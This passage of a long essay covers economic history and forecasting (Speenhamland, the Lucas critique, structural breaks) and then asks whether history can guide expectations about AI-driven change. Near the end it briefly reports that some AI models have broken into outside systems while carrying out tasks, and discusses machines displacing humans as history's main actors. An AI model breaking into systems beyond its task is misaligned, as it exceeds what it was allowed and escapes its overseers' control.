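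Using a series published in 2015, Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The profit share rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

Allen had partly anticipated this objection. He calculated labour's share entirely in money values, which avoids choosing a price index, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But in 2019 he used tables from the period that listed the incomes of different classes, and got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. That makes a large shift from workers to capitalists look doubtful. A lag in living standards is easier to defend, though its size depends on which wage series one trusts.

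Slow wage growth may have been an achievement. Population growth tripled, from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% in the next fifty years. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, that much extra population would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but instead they rose by 11.6%.

### Speenhamland

In May 1795, with bread prices soaring, magistrates in Berkshire met at Speenhamland and set a scale of aid for the poor based on family size and the price of bread. Where wages fell below this scale, the parish made up the difference from a local property tax. Similar support for people in work continued in parts of rural England until 1834, when Parliament passed a new Poor Law meant to make able-bodied applicants enter a workhouse.

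Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, gave the best-known account of this overlap in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that parish support went from protecting workers' incomes to holding them down. Farmers could cut wages because the parish would make up the loss, and workers couldn't resist because the law banned trade unions. Because workers lived on a mixture of pay and relief, they also failed to see themselves as a class with its own interests. Polanyi thought the same support might have raised wages if unions had been legal, so on this view the damage came from combining an old protection with a labour market in which workers could not yet organise.

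Polanyi's opponents agreed with him that poor relief had done harm. Free-market writers since Thomas Malthus had held that it made people idle and encouraged them to have children they couldn't support. Marx and Engels thought it let farmers pay less than a living wage. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) traces much of this agreement to a single source, the Royal Commission report that led to the 1834 law. Left and right were mostly relying on the same testimony, so their agreement was not independent support. The commissioners had largely made up their minds before they collected that testimony. They gathered hundreds of stories from parish officials, mostly clergy, and rarely questioned anyone who received relief.

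The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read half of Polanyi's manuscript in 1943 and warned that it greatly overstated how widespread Speenhamland was, but Polanyi had already sent the book to the publisher. Later research proved Cole right about the bread scale. One historian looked at sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself and found none that used it at any point up to 1834. In more than 700 parishes in the south-east, spending on relief rose with the price of wheat and fell almost as soon as the price did. This is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' belief that allowances created ever-growing demand for relief.

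Farming didn't collapse either. English wheat output roughly doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working on farms rose by only about 8%. Farm workers' money wages were about 50% higher in 1834 than in 1790, although they had fallen sharply after the Napoleonic Wars. Block and Somers blame rural poverty on that post-war slump, the loss of cottage industries to northern factories, enclosure of common land, and winter unemployment, which threshing machines made worse. Relief was highest where poverty was worst because parishes were responding to poverty, but the commissioners concluded that relief had caused it.

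Block and Somers's argument is weaker if it is taken to mean that wage support was rare. The bread scale was rare, but other forms of support were not. Clark and Page (2008) report in *Welfare Reform, 1834* that 81 of 261 rural parishes surveyed in 1832–33 guaranteed a family with three young children an income at least as high as a farm labourer's ordinary wage. In those parishes, a father could in principle work harder and be no better off.

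Clark and Page therefore tested whether such support did any damage. The 1834 law cut relief sharply in generous parishes and hardly at all elsewhere, so they could compare changes in land rents across parishes. If relief had only moved money from property owners to the poor, cutting it by £1 should have raised rents by £1. If it had also made workers idle, rents should have risen by more, because land would have become more profitable once people worked harder. If relief had substituted for wages, rents should have risen by less, because farmers would have had to raise wages to keep their workers.

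Their preferred estimate is that rents rose by about £0.25 for each £1 cut from relief. People did not leave the parishes with the deepest cuts, as they should have if relief had been keeping surplus workers in the countryside. The rent estimate is rough because the pre-reform rents come from individual plots of land, not whole parishes. Without adjusting for local differences such as population density, the estimate rises to about £1.04, so relief may have done some modest harm. Neither result resembles the ruin that the commissioners described. However, the economic historian George Boyer found that relief raised birth rates, so Malthus may have been right about that.

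Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues estimate in *The New Poor Law and the Health of the Population* that the cuts raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8–10% and shortened rural life expectancy by 2–4%.

The story of Speenhamland continued to influence policy long after the parishes stopped paying. In 1969, when President Nixon was considering a minimum income for poor American families, White House aide Martin Anderson circulated extracts from Polanyi as a warning. Nixon asked for a check on the history, and officials consulted historians. The Senate eventually rejected the plan. A Canadian newspaper cited Speenhamland against a similar idea in 2000. Block and Somers also think the story helped prepare opinion for the American welfare reform of 1996, which ended poor families' entitlement to assistance. They can't show that any of these decisions would have gone differently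 without it. There are other arguments against a guaranteed income, but Speenhamland is poor evidence against one, and policymakers were still using the story decades after historians began to discredit it in the 1960s.

### Master and servant in American industry

The American law of master and servant, the feudal remnant that Orren describes, lasted into the 1930s partly because judges had developed it case by case, so elections had little effect on it. Parliament, by contrast, could rewrite the Poor Law with one Act. American employers who ran some of the most modern factories in the world relied on master-and-servant rules that were older than the country. Courts decided much of what these employers could demand of a worker, and they often blocked strikes by injunction.

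Orren thinks American unions completed the country's liberal order by ending judges' control over the workplace. Historians have often asked why American labour failed to produce a strong socialist movement, a question she thinks misses this achievement.

It is less clear that the law simply survived from before industrialisation. American work took many legal forms in the early nineteenth century, and it was during industrialisation that judges in Massachusetts and elsewhere extended the language of master and servant to wage labour in general. On this reading, courts were putting an old rule to a new use, which is closer to conversion than to survival. Orren's argument is partly compatible with this, because what mattered to the worker was that the employer's authority came from the old law, whenever judges had applied it. But it weakens the idea that the law was a feudal remnant that industry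 had not yet reached.

Britain and Europe followed a similar pattern to the United States. *The Persistent Servant* describes employers there keeping a legal claim over their workers' labour until the end of the nineteenth century, even where there was a contract. Liberal ideas about freedom did not straightforwardly produce free labour, according to *Freedom of Contract and Freedom of Person*. The older order may also have lasted beyond the 1930s. Tippett, in *The Master-Servant Doctrine*, finds the employer's right to control and govern workers, along with a duty to support them, still present in modern employment law and management.

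### Was the Industrial Revolution sudden?

Economic historians once thought that British output took off around 1800. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, or nearly 50% over the thirty years. Crafts and Knick Harley later put growth at only 0.38% a year between 1780 and 1830, partly because they gave less weight to cotton, the fastest-growing large industry. In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated it at 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, or about 10% over the thirty years. Growth then rose to 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860.

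Part of any such growth comes from using more machinery per worker. Economists attribute the growth that remains after allowing for labour, capital and land to total factor productivity, which they treat as a rough measure of better technology and organisation. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) puts total factor productivity growth at 0.32% a year between 1770 and 1800, 0.38% between 1800 and 1830, and 0.64% between 1830 and 1860. He concludes that growth accelerated gradually, with no "take-off".

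Most of the argument is now about how gradual the Industrial Revolution was. Peter Temin used trade records to argue that many industries besides the famous ones were becoming more productive, so growth could have been somewhat faster than Crafts and Harley believed. Humphries and Weisdorf think modern growth began more than two centuries earlier than the usual date, as people worked more days a year. That would make the Industrial Revolution a late stage of growth that was already under way.

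Steam power spread slowly, which helps explain why growth was slow at first. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Between 1800 and 1830, steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers, and farming and most services other than transport had changed little.

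National totals don't show what happened inside those industries. Suppose an industry that makes up 5% of the economy doubles its productivity in ten years. It grows about 7% a year, which anyone working in it will notice, but it adds only about a third of a percentage point to annual national growth. Cotton weaving went from 10% to 95% powered in the twenty-five years after 1820, a sudden change by most standards, while the national figures were rising slowly.

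Daily life doesn't follow either measure closely. Women across rural England had spun yarn at home for generations, but in the late eighteenth century factories took that work away, leaving many families dependent on a man's wage. The lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, so industrialisation moved some people up into a new kind of job. A Lancashire weaver born in 1780 could have started work when pay was rising fast and, at fifty, been earning what weavers earned in 1770. A farm labourer in the same county might have seen hardly any change over those fifty years in what a week's wages would buy.

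## When does knowledge learned in one order hold in another?

A handloom weaver in 1805 who expected pay to keep rising, as it had for thirty-five years, would have been badly wrong, because factories with power looms were soon making the same cloth more cheaply.

The rise in weavers' pay was a regularity, an observed pattern that may hold only under certain conditions. A mechanism is the causal process that produces a regularity and explains when it will stop. Economists and statisticians have described the difference fairly exactly, partly because economic forecasts have failed so often.

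### Autonomy

The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the classic account in 1944, using the example of a car. Suppose someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting table may be very accurate, and it is all a driver needs to hold a given speed on that road. But the table doesn't show how the engine works, and it may be wrong as soon as a part wears out or the road turns uphill, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold.

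The throttle table lacks what Haavelmo called autonomy, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. To define it, he imagined all the structures an economy might have. A relation, such as the link between the price of bread and the amount people buy, holds in some of these structures and not in others. The larger the share in which it holds, the greater its autonomy. Nobody can calculate that share, and Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relations an art that rests on intuition and factual knowledge. His one general guide was that a relation made by combining several others usually has less autonomy than any of them, because it depends on all of them at once.

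A relation can last for decades without being autonomous, because the conditions that would break it may not have occurred. The throttle table may work for years if nobody drives the car uphill.

Even a long record can therefore mislead if an important factor barely changed during it. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence (how much the outcome would change if the factor did) from its factual influence (how much it contributed to the changes in a particular set of data). A road's slope has a large potential influence on a car's speed but no factual influence in tests on flat ground. Researchers tend to drop such factors because a simpler theory fits the data equally well. When one of them later changes, the structure of the economy seems to break, although the theory they discarded might have explained the change.

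A participant in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* said that an underlying parameter may link the past to a future "under a new economic regime" by keeping its value, even if the average outcome in given circumstances changes.

### A wage that stops following productivity

The figures in this example are invented. An employer will pay no more for an hour's work than the work is worth, or than a machine would cost to do it. Competition between employers pushes the wage up to the lower of these two limits. The value of what a worker produces rises by 10% a year, while the cost of the machine halves.

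| Year | Worker's product (£ an hour) | Cost of equivalent machine (£ an hour) | Wage (£ an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In the first two years, wages follow productivity exactly. A researcher who knew only those years would predict a wage of £36.30 in year three, which is 45% too high, and more than three times the true wage in year four. Yet employers followed the same rule throughout, paying the lower of the worker's productivity and the machine's cost. In year three, the machine became cheaper.

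More wage data from the first two years wouldn't have helped. Even daily records would have shown a perfect fit, because the machine's cost could affect wages but wasn't yet doing so. The researcher needed data on that cost and a reason to look at it. Someone who understood the mechanism and expected both trends to continue could have calculated in year two that the lines would cross about halfway to year three.

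The mechanism works only if the machine does the whole job as well as the worker, employers can get enough machines, and no law or union holds the wage up. Still, the example resembles what happened to British cotton weavers. In Ulster, where hand weavers were cheap enough to keep their work for longer, an observer could have gone on thinking that power looms did not affect wages.

### The Lucas critique

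The employers in that example react only to current costs. Real people also plan ahead, which is another reason regularities can fail. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies.

Those models consisted of rules describing how people behave, such as how much of their income households spend. This behaviour depends partly on what people expect to happen. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their behaviour, so a model fitted to the old behaviour wrongly predicts the new policy's effects.

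One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier economists had estimated its effect by assuming each tax change was permanent. But governments used the credit to stimulate investment in bad years, so firms had reason to expect it to end soon and to buy while it lasted. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and equipment that loses 15% of its value annually, he calculated that the temporary credit raises investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method would predict. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this figure somewhat.

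His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread rise. If bread has become more valuable compared with other goods, it makes sense to bake more. If all prices are rising, it doesn't. The baker can't tell at first, so bakes a little more. Lucas wrote this as

output = normal output + θβ × (actual price level − expected price level)

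where all the quantities are logarithms. Here β measures how readily producers shift work from one period to another, and θ is the weight they give to the possibility that only their own price has risen. Lucas showed that θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected.

In a period of steady policy, an economist will find a stable link between inflation and output. If a government tries to exploit the link with permanently higher inflation, output won't stay higher, because bakers come to expect the inflation and bake the normal amount. More erratic policy also weakens the link. If τ² and σ² are equal, θ is one half. If σ² then triples, θ falls to one quarter, and the same surprise moves output half as much.

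Lucas thought some quantities do not change with policy. He expected β to be reasonably stable over time and between countries at a similar level of development, and he saw no reason for τ² to depend on how governments manage demand. The slope of the Phillips curve depends on both of these and on σ², which policy can alter, so the slope is less durable than β or τ². This is an example of Haavelmo's point about combined relations.

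The critique applies even to models that forecast well. Forecasters in the 1970s did well partly because they kept adjusting their equations. When a model's predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its next predictions by the average error. This improved the forecast for the next quarter but didn't show what a new policy would do.

Lucas proposed that governments follow rules that they announce and people understand. People's responses then become more predictable, because they and the economist expect the same thing. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained much of the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together. They looked for changes in behaviour after policy changed, and generally concluded that the main causes were different. The econometrician David Hendry raises a deeper difficulty in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures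 of Modern Macroeconomics*. Economists responded to Lucas with models built on people's expectations, but those models also break down when the economy shifts unexpectedly. A large change in social order is likely to be such a shift.

The point about permanence applies directly to pilots such as Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic. A clinic that expects AI prescribing to end within a year has little reason to dismiss staff or redesign its work around it. A permanent law could therefore have much larger effects than the pilot, even if the software and the patients were the same. (A temporary tax credit makes firms hurry, but a temporary permission probably makes them wait.)

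### Carrying a result from one population to another

Lucas gave reasons why an old result might fail in new conditions. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when a result carries over. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to a finding and seldom state the assumptions that would justify using it elsewhere. Stating an assumption clearly invites more criticism than listing threats, which looks prudent.

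In the main example, researchers in Los Angeles assign a treatment at random and measure its effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. A diagram of the problem has three points, labelled "age", "treatment" and "outcome". An arrow runs from treatment to outcome. Another runs from age to treatment, because older people seek it more often, and a third from age to outcome, because age affects health. A small square with an arrow to age shows that the two cities differ in how old people are. No square points to outcome, because people of the same age are assumed to respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

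Given that diagram, the effect in New York is

the sum, over all age groups, of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × that group's share of New York's population)

Where the square points determines whether researchers can apply the trial's result in New York. If it points only to treatment, because New Yorkers are more or less willing to seek it, the overall effect carries over unchanged, since random assignment in the trial already removed the influence of who chooses treatment. If a square points to outcome, New Yorkers may respond differently from trial participants of the same age, and researchers need new evidence from New York. If squares point to every variable, the two places have no known mechanism in common and nothing carries over.

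Researchers can't tell from the data alone where the square belongs. Suppose they recorded how well people spoke the language but not their age, and New Yorkers spoke it better. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the treatment's effect may differ and needs adjusting. If people in both cities are the same age but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, it needs no adjustment. The recorded figures could be identical in both cases. As Pearl and Bareinboim emphasise, researchers need to know why two populations differ as well as by how much.

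Their method assumes that researchers know enough to draw the diagram, but for a new social order that knowledge is often in dispute. Researchers also can't survey a society that doesn't exist yet, whereas they can look up the ages of New Yorkers. Measurement is easier during an overlap period because part of the newer order is already operating.

### Two sectors with different rules

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an economy has an old sector and a new one. In the old sector, a 1% rise in productivity raises wages by 0.8%. In the new sector, where employers use the gain to replace people, the same rise lowers wages by 0.2%. If s is the share of workers in the new sector and average wages start out equal in both, the average effect is

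0.8 × (1 − s) − 0.2 × s = 0.8 − s

With 10% of workers in the new sector, the average effect is 0.7. At 50% it is 0.3, at 80% it is zero, and at 90% it is −0.1. The average changes only because the share of workers in each sector changes, while the rule within each sector stays the same. An economist who measured only the average would see the link between productivity and pay weaken for years and then reverse, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that employers everywhere had become less generous.

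This is the New York calculation with sectors in place of age groups. It works if people track the effects in each sector separately and know the current shares. If an economist instead pools data from a period when the new sector's share averaged 40%, they might estimate an effect of about 0.4. That figure is wrong for every worker in the old sector and has the wrong sign for every worker in the new one. It is right for the economy as a whole only when the new sector's share is near 40%.

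Whether knowledge is still reliable therefore depends on who uses it and for what. A worker who stays in the old sector can keep relying on the 0.8 figure, but a finance ministry that uses it to forecast national wages will make a growing error.

The example's weakest point is its assumption that the sectors don't affect each other. People who lose work in the new sector may look for jobs in the old one and push wages down there. The rule in the old sector would then change too, and the diagram would need a square pointing to outcome. Past experience can also change behaviour. Haavelmo noted that acting on a decision may put people in a new position from which they see things differently. A worker who has lost one job to a machine may accept lower pay in the next for more security, even if productivity and prices return to what they were.

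### Why forecasts fail after a shift in averages

The average in the two-sector economy drifts slowly. In economics, a structural break is a change, often abrupt, in the relations between economic variables. Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that the main cause of forecast failure is one kind of break, the location shift, which is a change in the average level around which a variable fluctuates.

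*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows why with a simple model. A forecaster starts from a variable's long-run average and adjusts for how far other factors are from their own averages. Suppose unemployment averages 5% and rises when interest rates are above normal. If its sensitivity to interest rates doubles, the forecasts become less accurate, but they are too high in some years and too low in others. If the long-run average moves to 8%, every forecast is about three points too low until the forecaster notices, even if the model described the past perfectly. Leaving out a relevant factor does little harm as long as that factor's average stays the same.

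Many economic models make the problem worse because they assume that the economy returns to its normal path after a shock. After a location shift, their forecasts keep moving back towards the old average.

British output per hour, for example, grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025). A five-year forecast based on the first rate ends up almost 9% too high if the second one applies. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and Hendry describe how the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the UK government's official forecasts, long went on predicting a return to the old trend. Its successive forecasts were therefore too high. A method that quickly replaces the old average with a recent one would have cut the typical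 error by two-thirds, using only data available at the time.

Castle and Hendry put the shift in trend at around 2011 but add that it was unclear at the time. One reason is that statisticians have to estimate output for firms that haven't yet reported, using rules that predate the shift, so the first figures can partly hide it. Castle and colleagues also point out that a single odd figure may reflect either a break or a measurement error. A forecaster should follow the figure if it reflects a break and disregard it if it reflects an error.

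Ordinary variation further delays detection. Suppose annual growth usually varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. By a common statistical standard (two standard errors), a fall of 1.7 points in the average would take about four years to detect, and a fall of half a point would take 36 years. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests that can find a break whose date isn't known in advance, and applies them to American productivity. But these tests need data from after the break, so they are more useful to historians than to people living through a change.

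The British argument continued in 2025. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had earlier left its medium-term forecast unchanged, citing volatile data and temporary factors, according to City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves*. *Navigating in the fog*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, argued that the latest weak figures gave no immediate reason for a cut, since statisticians often revise them heavily. In November the OBR cut its forecast. The rebounds it had expected after the pandemic and the energy crisis had "not materialised", the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) reports. It now expected underlying productivity to grow by 0.7% in 2026 and 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Waiting for better data was reasonable each time, but it kept the official forecast too high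 for most of the years since the financial crisis.

Fast-adapting methods reduce such errors without explaining anything. Castle and colleagues compared forecasts of annual British growth between 2008 and 2011. One elaborate model that fitted the past closely had a typical error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a simple model that added its latest error to its next forecast. But a method like that can't be used to predict a break or to work out how a government should respond to one.

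Forecasting the break itself is much harder. Castle and colleagues list six requirements. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, and the model must already include it. Forecasters also need a workable way to choose the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to use. In the invented wage example, the machine's falling cost met these requirements. In reality, people often learn only after the break which series they should have watched.

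When a known relation stops holding, understanding why can sometimes make it useful again. In 2020 British output fell by a record amount, and an established model predicted a large jump in unemployment. The jump didn't happen because the government was paying employers to keep staff on furlough. Once economists added the policy to the model, its forecasts became accurate again. The usual link between output and jobs had depended on employers having to pay idle workers themselves, which was so normal that nobody had needed to state it.

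### Which knowledge lasts longest?

Haavelmo's idea of autonomy suggests a rough ranking of knowledge by durability. The more conditions must stay the same for a claim to hold, the sooner a change of social order is likely to make it false.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logical and physical limits | A trial that observes patients for five years takes at least five years | No change of law, custom or ownership |
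| Incentive and selection arguments | Firms that keep losing money tend to close | Someone covers their losses |
| Institutional patterns | Patients get prescriptions from doctors | A new law, or drift under an old one |
| Estimated numbers | A 1% rise in productivity raises wages by 0.8% | Any of the above that matters to the number, or a new mix of sectors |

An estimated number is usually the least likely of the four kinds of knowledge to hold in another order, because it depends on the other three. The effect of productivity on pay, for example, depends on what machines can physically do, on what employers gain by using them, and on the laws and unions that limit employers' choices. Incentive arguments are more likely to hold because they require only people who want something and can pursue it, and very different societies have such people. These arguments can still fail, as Stark's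 Hungarian managers knew when they doubted that profit would decide which firms survived. AI may also remove conditions these arguments assume, such as that whoever does the work wants to be paid.

The most durable claims tend to be the least specific. A physical limit can rule out some futures but seldom narrows them to one, and an incentive argument often gives the direction of an effect without its size. People planning a budget or a pension need numerical estimates, which are the first to go out of date.

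British unemployment is a serious counterexample to the ranking. Castle and colleagues relate it to the gap between the real interest rate and the economy's real growth rate. Unemployment tends to rise when the interest rate is above the growth rate and fall when it is below. They describe this relation as fairly constant for about 150 years, with a long-run unemployment rate of 5% and a one-for-one response to the gap. The ranking puts estimated numbers like these among the least durable kind of knowledge, yet they held through the end of the gold standard, two world wars and the building of the welfare state. They also worked well after 2008, when output fell by 6% but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, because interest rates had fallen too.

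The relation may have lasted because it stays close to a durable incentive. Firms hire when they expect sales to grow faster than the cost of borrowing, and this was as true in 1870 as in 2010. Or it may depend on conditions that could have changed but happened not to, in which case its long record is evidence of persistence, not autonomy. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right. The relation was also less reliable in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment itself shifted and simpler methods that adapted quickly gave better forecasts. The ranking is therefore only a starting presumption, and a number with a long record across very different conditions deserves more trust than its place in the table suggests.

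Incentive arguments can also deserve less trust than their broad application suggests, because they may correctly predict the direction of an effect without establishing its size. The commissioners behind the 1834 Poor Law were right that a guaranteed income gives a labourer less reason to work, and this would be true in almost any society. But the ruin they blamed on relief depended on how strongly labourers responded, which had to be estimated from evidence. Clark and Page's estimate showed that the harm was modest at most.

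## Can change be so new that history teaches nothing about it?

At the end of *Democracy in America*, in 1840, the French writer and politician Alexis de Tocqueville looked as far back as antiquity for a society like the one he had described and found none. "The past has ceased to throw its light upon the future," he wrote. If he was right, the methods for carrying knowledge from one social order to another have no applicable knowledge to carry.

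Tocqueville's own work suggests that he overstated the problem. He travelled to the United States in 1831 partly because he expected France to become more equal too and wanted to see what that would be like. He was still learning from experience, though it was another country's. His 1856 study of the old French monarchy also used the past to explain much about the France he lived in, arguing that the Revolution had kept and extended the monarchy's centralised administration.

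### History as life's teacher

The Roman orator Cicero called history *magistra vitae*, life's teacher, and educated Europeans treated it as one for some eighteen centuries. A prince facing a rebellion could read how earlier princes had handled theirs. This makes sense if human nature stays the same and similar situations recur. In *Futures Past*, the German historian Reinhart Koselleck (2004) argues that people lost confidence in history as a guide between about 1750 and 1850.

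His chapter *Historia Magistra Vitae* (2004) begins with a meeting of Prussian officials in 1811, where one of them, Oelssen, wanted to print paper money to pay the state's debts. Friedrich von Raumer, then a secretary to the chancellor, asked whether he had forgotten what Thucydides wrote about the evils of too much paper money in Athens. Oelssen didn't want to look ignorant, so he agreed that this was important experience. Raumer had made the example up, since Athens had no paper money, but an appeal to ancient history could still win an argument.

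Koselleck describes the change with two terms. The "space of experience" is what people remember or have inherited from others, and the "horizon of expectation" is what they hope for, fear or plan. A peasant in 1600 mostly expected to live as earlier generations had, and hopes for something very different concerned the next world. Belief in progress, and then the French Revolution, led people to expect a future that differed from past experience. German writers had spoken of "histories" in the plural, each with its own lesson. In the late eighteenth century they began to speak of "history" as a single process. If that process never returns to the same point, no old example quite fits a new case.

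He later gave more weight to what stays the same. The *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, which opens a collection of his essays, emphasises "structures of repetition". One of his examples is a postman who brings news of a death. The death happens once, but the postman comes every morning because a postal service has the staff and budget to send him. Even a revolution takes place among thousands of such routines. So when *magistra vitae* declined, single examples lost authority, but it was still possible to learn how recurring arrangements work.

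### Simon's argument

In *History Begins in the Future*, the historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2018) thinks that some of the changes people now expect would break even this connection. He first claims that ideas about history, change and the future depend on one another. To say that something has a history is to say that it changes, and people can't think of human affairs as changing unless they can imagine a future different from the present.

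Enlightenment philosophers understood historical change as the development of one subject, such as humanity or reason, that remains the same throughout. The Marquis de Condorcet divided history into ten epochs, the last of which was still to come and gave the other nine their meaning. Women's suffrage fits this pattern well because an existing political community extended the vote to more of its members.

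Since 1945, Western societies have also imagined futures that don't fit this pattern. If machines became more intelligent than people and took control of events, they would replace humanity as the central subject of history rather than bring it to its next stage. Simon calls this unprecedented change, meaning the arrival of a subject with no past condition from which it could have developed.

If that is what people expect, a story of continuity misdescribes their expectation. Simon complains that such stories "domesticate the new". When people worry about robots, for example, historians tell them about medieval automata. Scholars have also debated whether humans began to reshape the planet with the steam engine 250 years ago or with hunting 11,000 years ago. Simon doubts that the earlier date would have helped delegates much at the 2015 United Nations climate conference.

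He still sees a use for historical knowledge. Historians could describe the past as a series of unprecedented changes, each replacing an old subject with a new one. This wouldn't let them forecast the next change, but it would make such a change thinkable, since ruptures would already be familiar.

Simon is describing how people perceive the future. His argument supports the claim that anyone who expects AI to replace humanity as the main actor can't consistently describe this as a further stage of human development. In his 2019 book, *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he writes that it doesn't matter to his argument whether any of these changes happens, so the argument is not evidence that AI will make historical knowledge useless.

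The book also shifts the definition. It groups nuclear war, climate catastrophe and superhuman AI together because each could take humanity past a point of no return, after which people lose control over their own condition. Nuclear war fits this definition much better than the earlier one, since it would create no new subject. But losing control has many precedents among conquered and enslaved peoples, though humanity as a whole has never lost it.

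### Is "unprecedented" already a comparison?

Nobody can know that something is unprecedented without looking at what came before, and Simon accepts this. Accepting it does little to weaken his argument, because someone could search every archive, find nothing similar and still have no idea what will happen next.

His proposal for a history of ruptures has a more serious problem. If earlier ruptures have something in common, such as how long they took or what survived them, historians can learn it, and the next rupture has precedents. If they don't, it is hard to see how knowing about them helps anyone understand a new one. The best answer is probably that people who know the past was full of surprises will take the possibility of another more seriously, which is useful but doesn't tell them what to prepare for.

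*How to Make Sense of the New Historical Condition?* (Marino, Tamm and Simon, 2023) discusses the same difficulty using the example of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people design still better ones. Simon says that once someone describes what lies beyond this point, the future they describe is no longer disconnected from the past. He isn't sure that anyone can work out how to think about such change using only what people already know. His point about description narrows his thesis considerably, because most predictions about advanced AI concern wages, wars, elections or illness, and by his own standard those predictions are still connected to experience.

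### Does the argument cover an overlap period?

In an overlap period, the people and institutions that past knowledge describes still exist. Utah's patients, doctors and legislators behave much like their predecessors, and knowledge about how medical boards defend their authority still describes an existing institution. In the 2023 interview, the historian Marek Tamm makes the related point that disconnected futures are only one of several kinds of future people now imagine, and that some of the others are nineteenth-century ideas of steady progress. This resembles Bloch's non-simultaneity, except that people living at the same time differ in what they expect as well as in what they have inherited.

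So the argument applies mainly to what comes after the overlap, but expecting a complete break can affect the overlap itself. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give an example in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Shortly after Donald Trump's election to a second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person answered that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to go anyway. Farrell and Shalizi think such beliefs were one of many causes of the cuts that followed. People who are sure the old order will soon be irrelevant have little reason to maintain it, and may do lasting damage if they are wrong.

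People living through an overlap between old and new social orders may also be unable to tell when it ends. Under gradual disempowerment, there might be no visible moment when humanity stops being the main actor, and historical knowledge would stop applying in some domains before others.

### Markets and bureaucracies as earlier ruptures

Farrell and Shalizi also sharply criticise the idea that AI is uniquely strange. In their view, the singularity "began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution". Markets and bureaucracies transformed human life, and people who suffered under them often saw them as monsters with minds of their own. Farrell and Shalizi call these institutions social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relationships between people.

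Such systems work by simplifying. A price condenses much information about production into one number. Grain dealers in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it themselves. This helped trade, but it also let the owners of grain elevators mix good wheat with bad until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Large language models are simplified representations of enormous collections of text, so Farrell and Shalizi would also ask what these models leave out and who gains from that. They expect that citizens will sometimes struggle, as the farmers did, to describe what AI is doing to them.

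They also point out that modern social science grew out of the shocks of industrialisation. Around the time when, in Koselleck's account, old examples stopped being enough, Europeans began to build disciplines for studying societies that had no close precedent. Unlike Europeans in 1780, people today already have those disciplines.

The reply works well against the idea that radical novelty began in 1945, but it is weaker on what Simon finds new about AI, because markets and bureaucracies are made of people. A clerk can refuse an order, and farmers can organise. If AI also does the clerk's work, that check is gone, and no earlier social technology removed it so completely.

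Farrell and Shalizi would answer that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Whatever their motives, companies now run these models as agents, and some models have broken into outside systems while carrying out a task. Farrell and Shalizi also argue that statistical models deal badly with anything really new. That may well be true of an unusual welfare claim, but it fits mathematics poorly, where AI has since solved famous open problems. They concede that AI is more than another of the old social technologies, and they do not try to predict where it will lead. Their approach is most convincing for the years in which AI works through existing ministries and firms.

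### Choosing what to compare AI with

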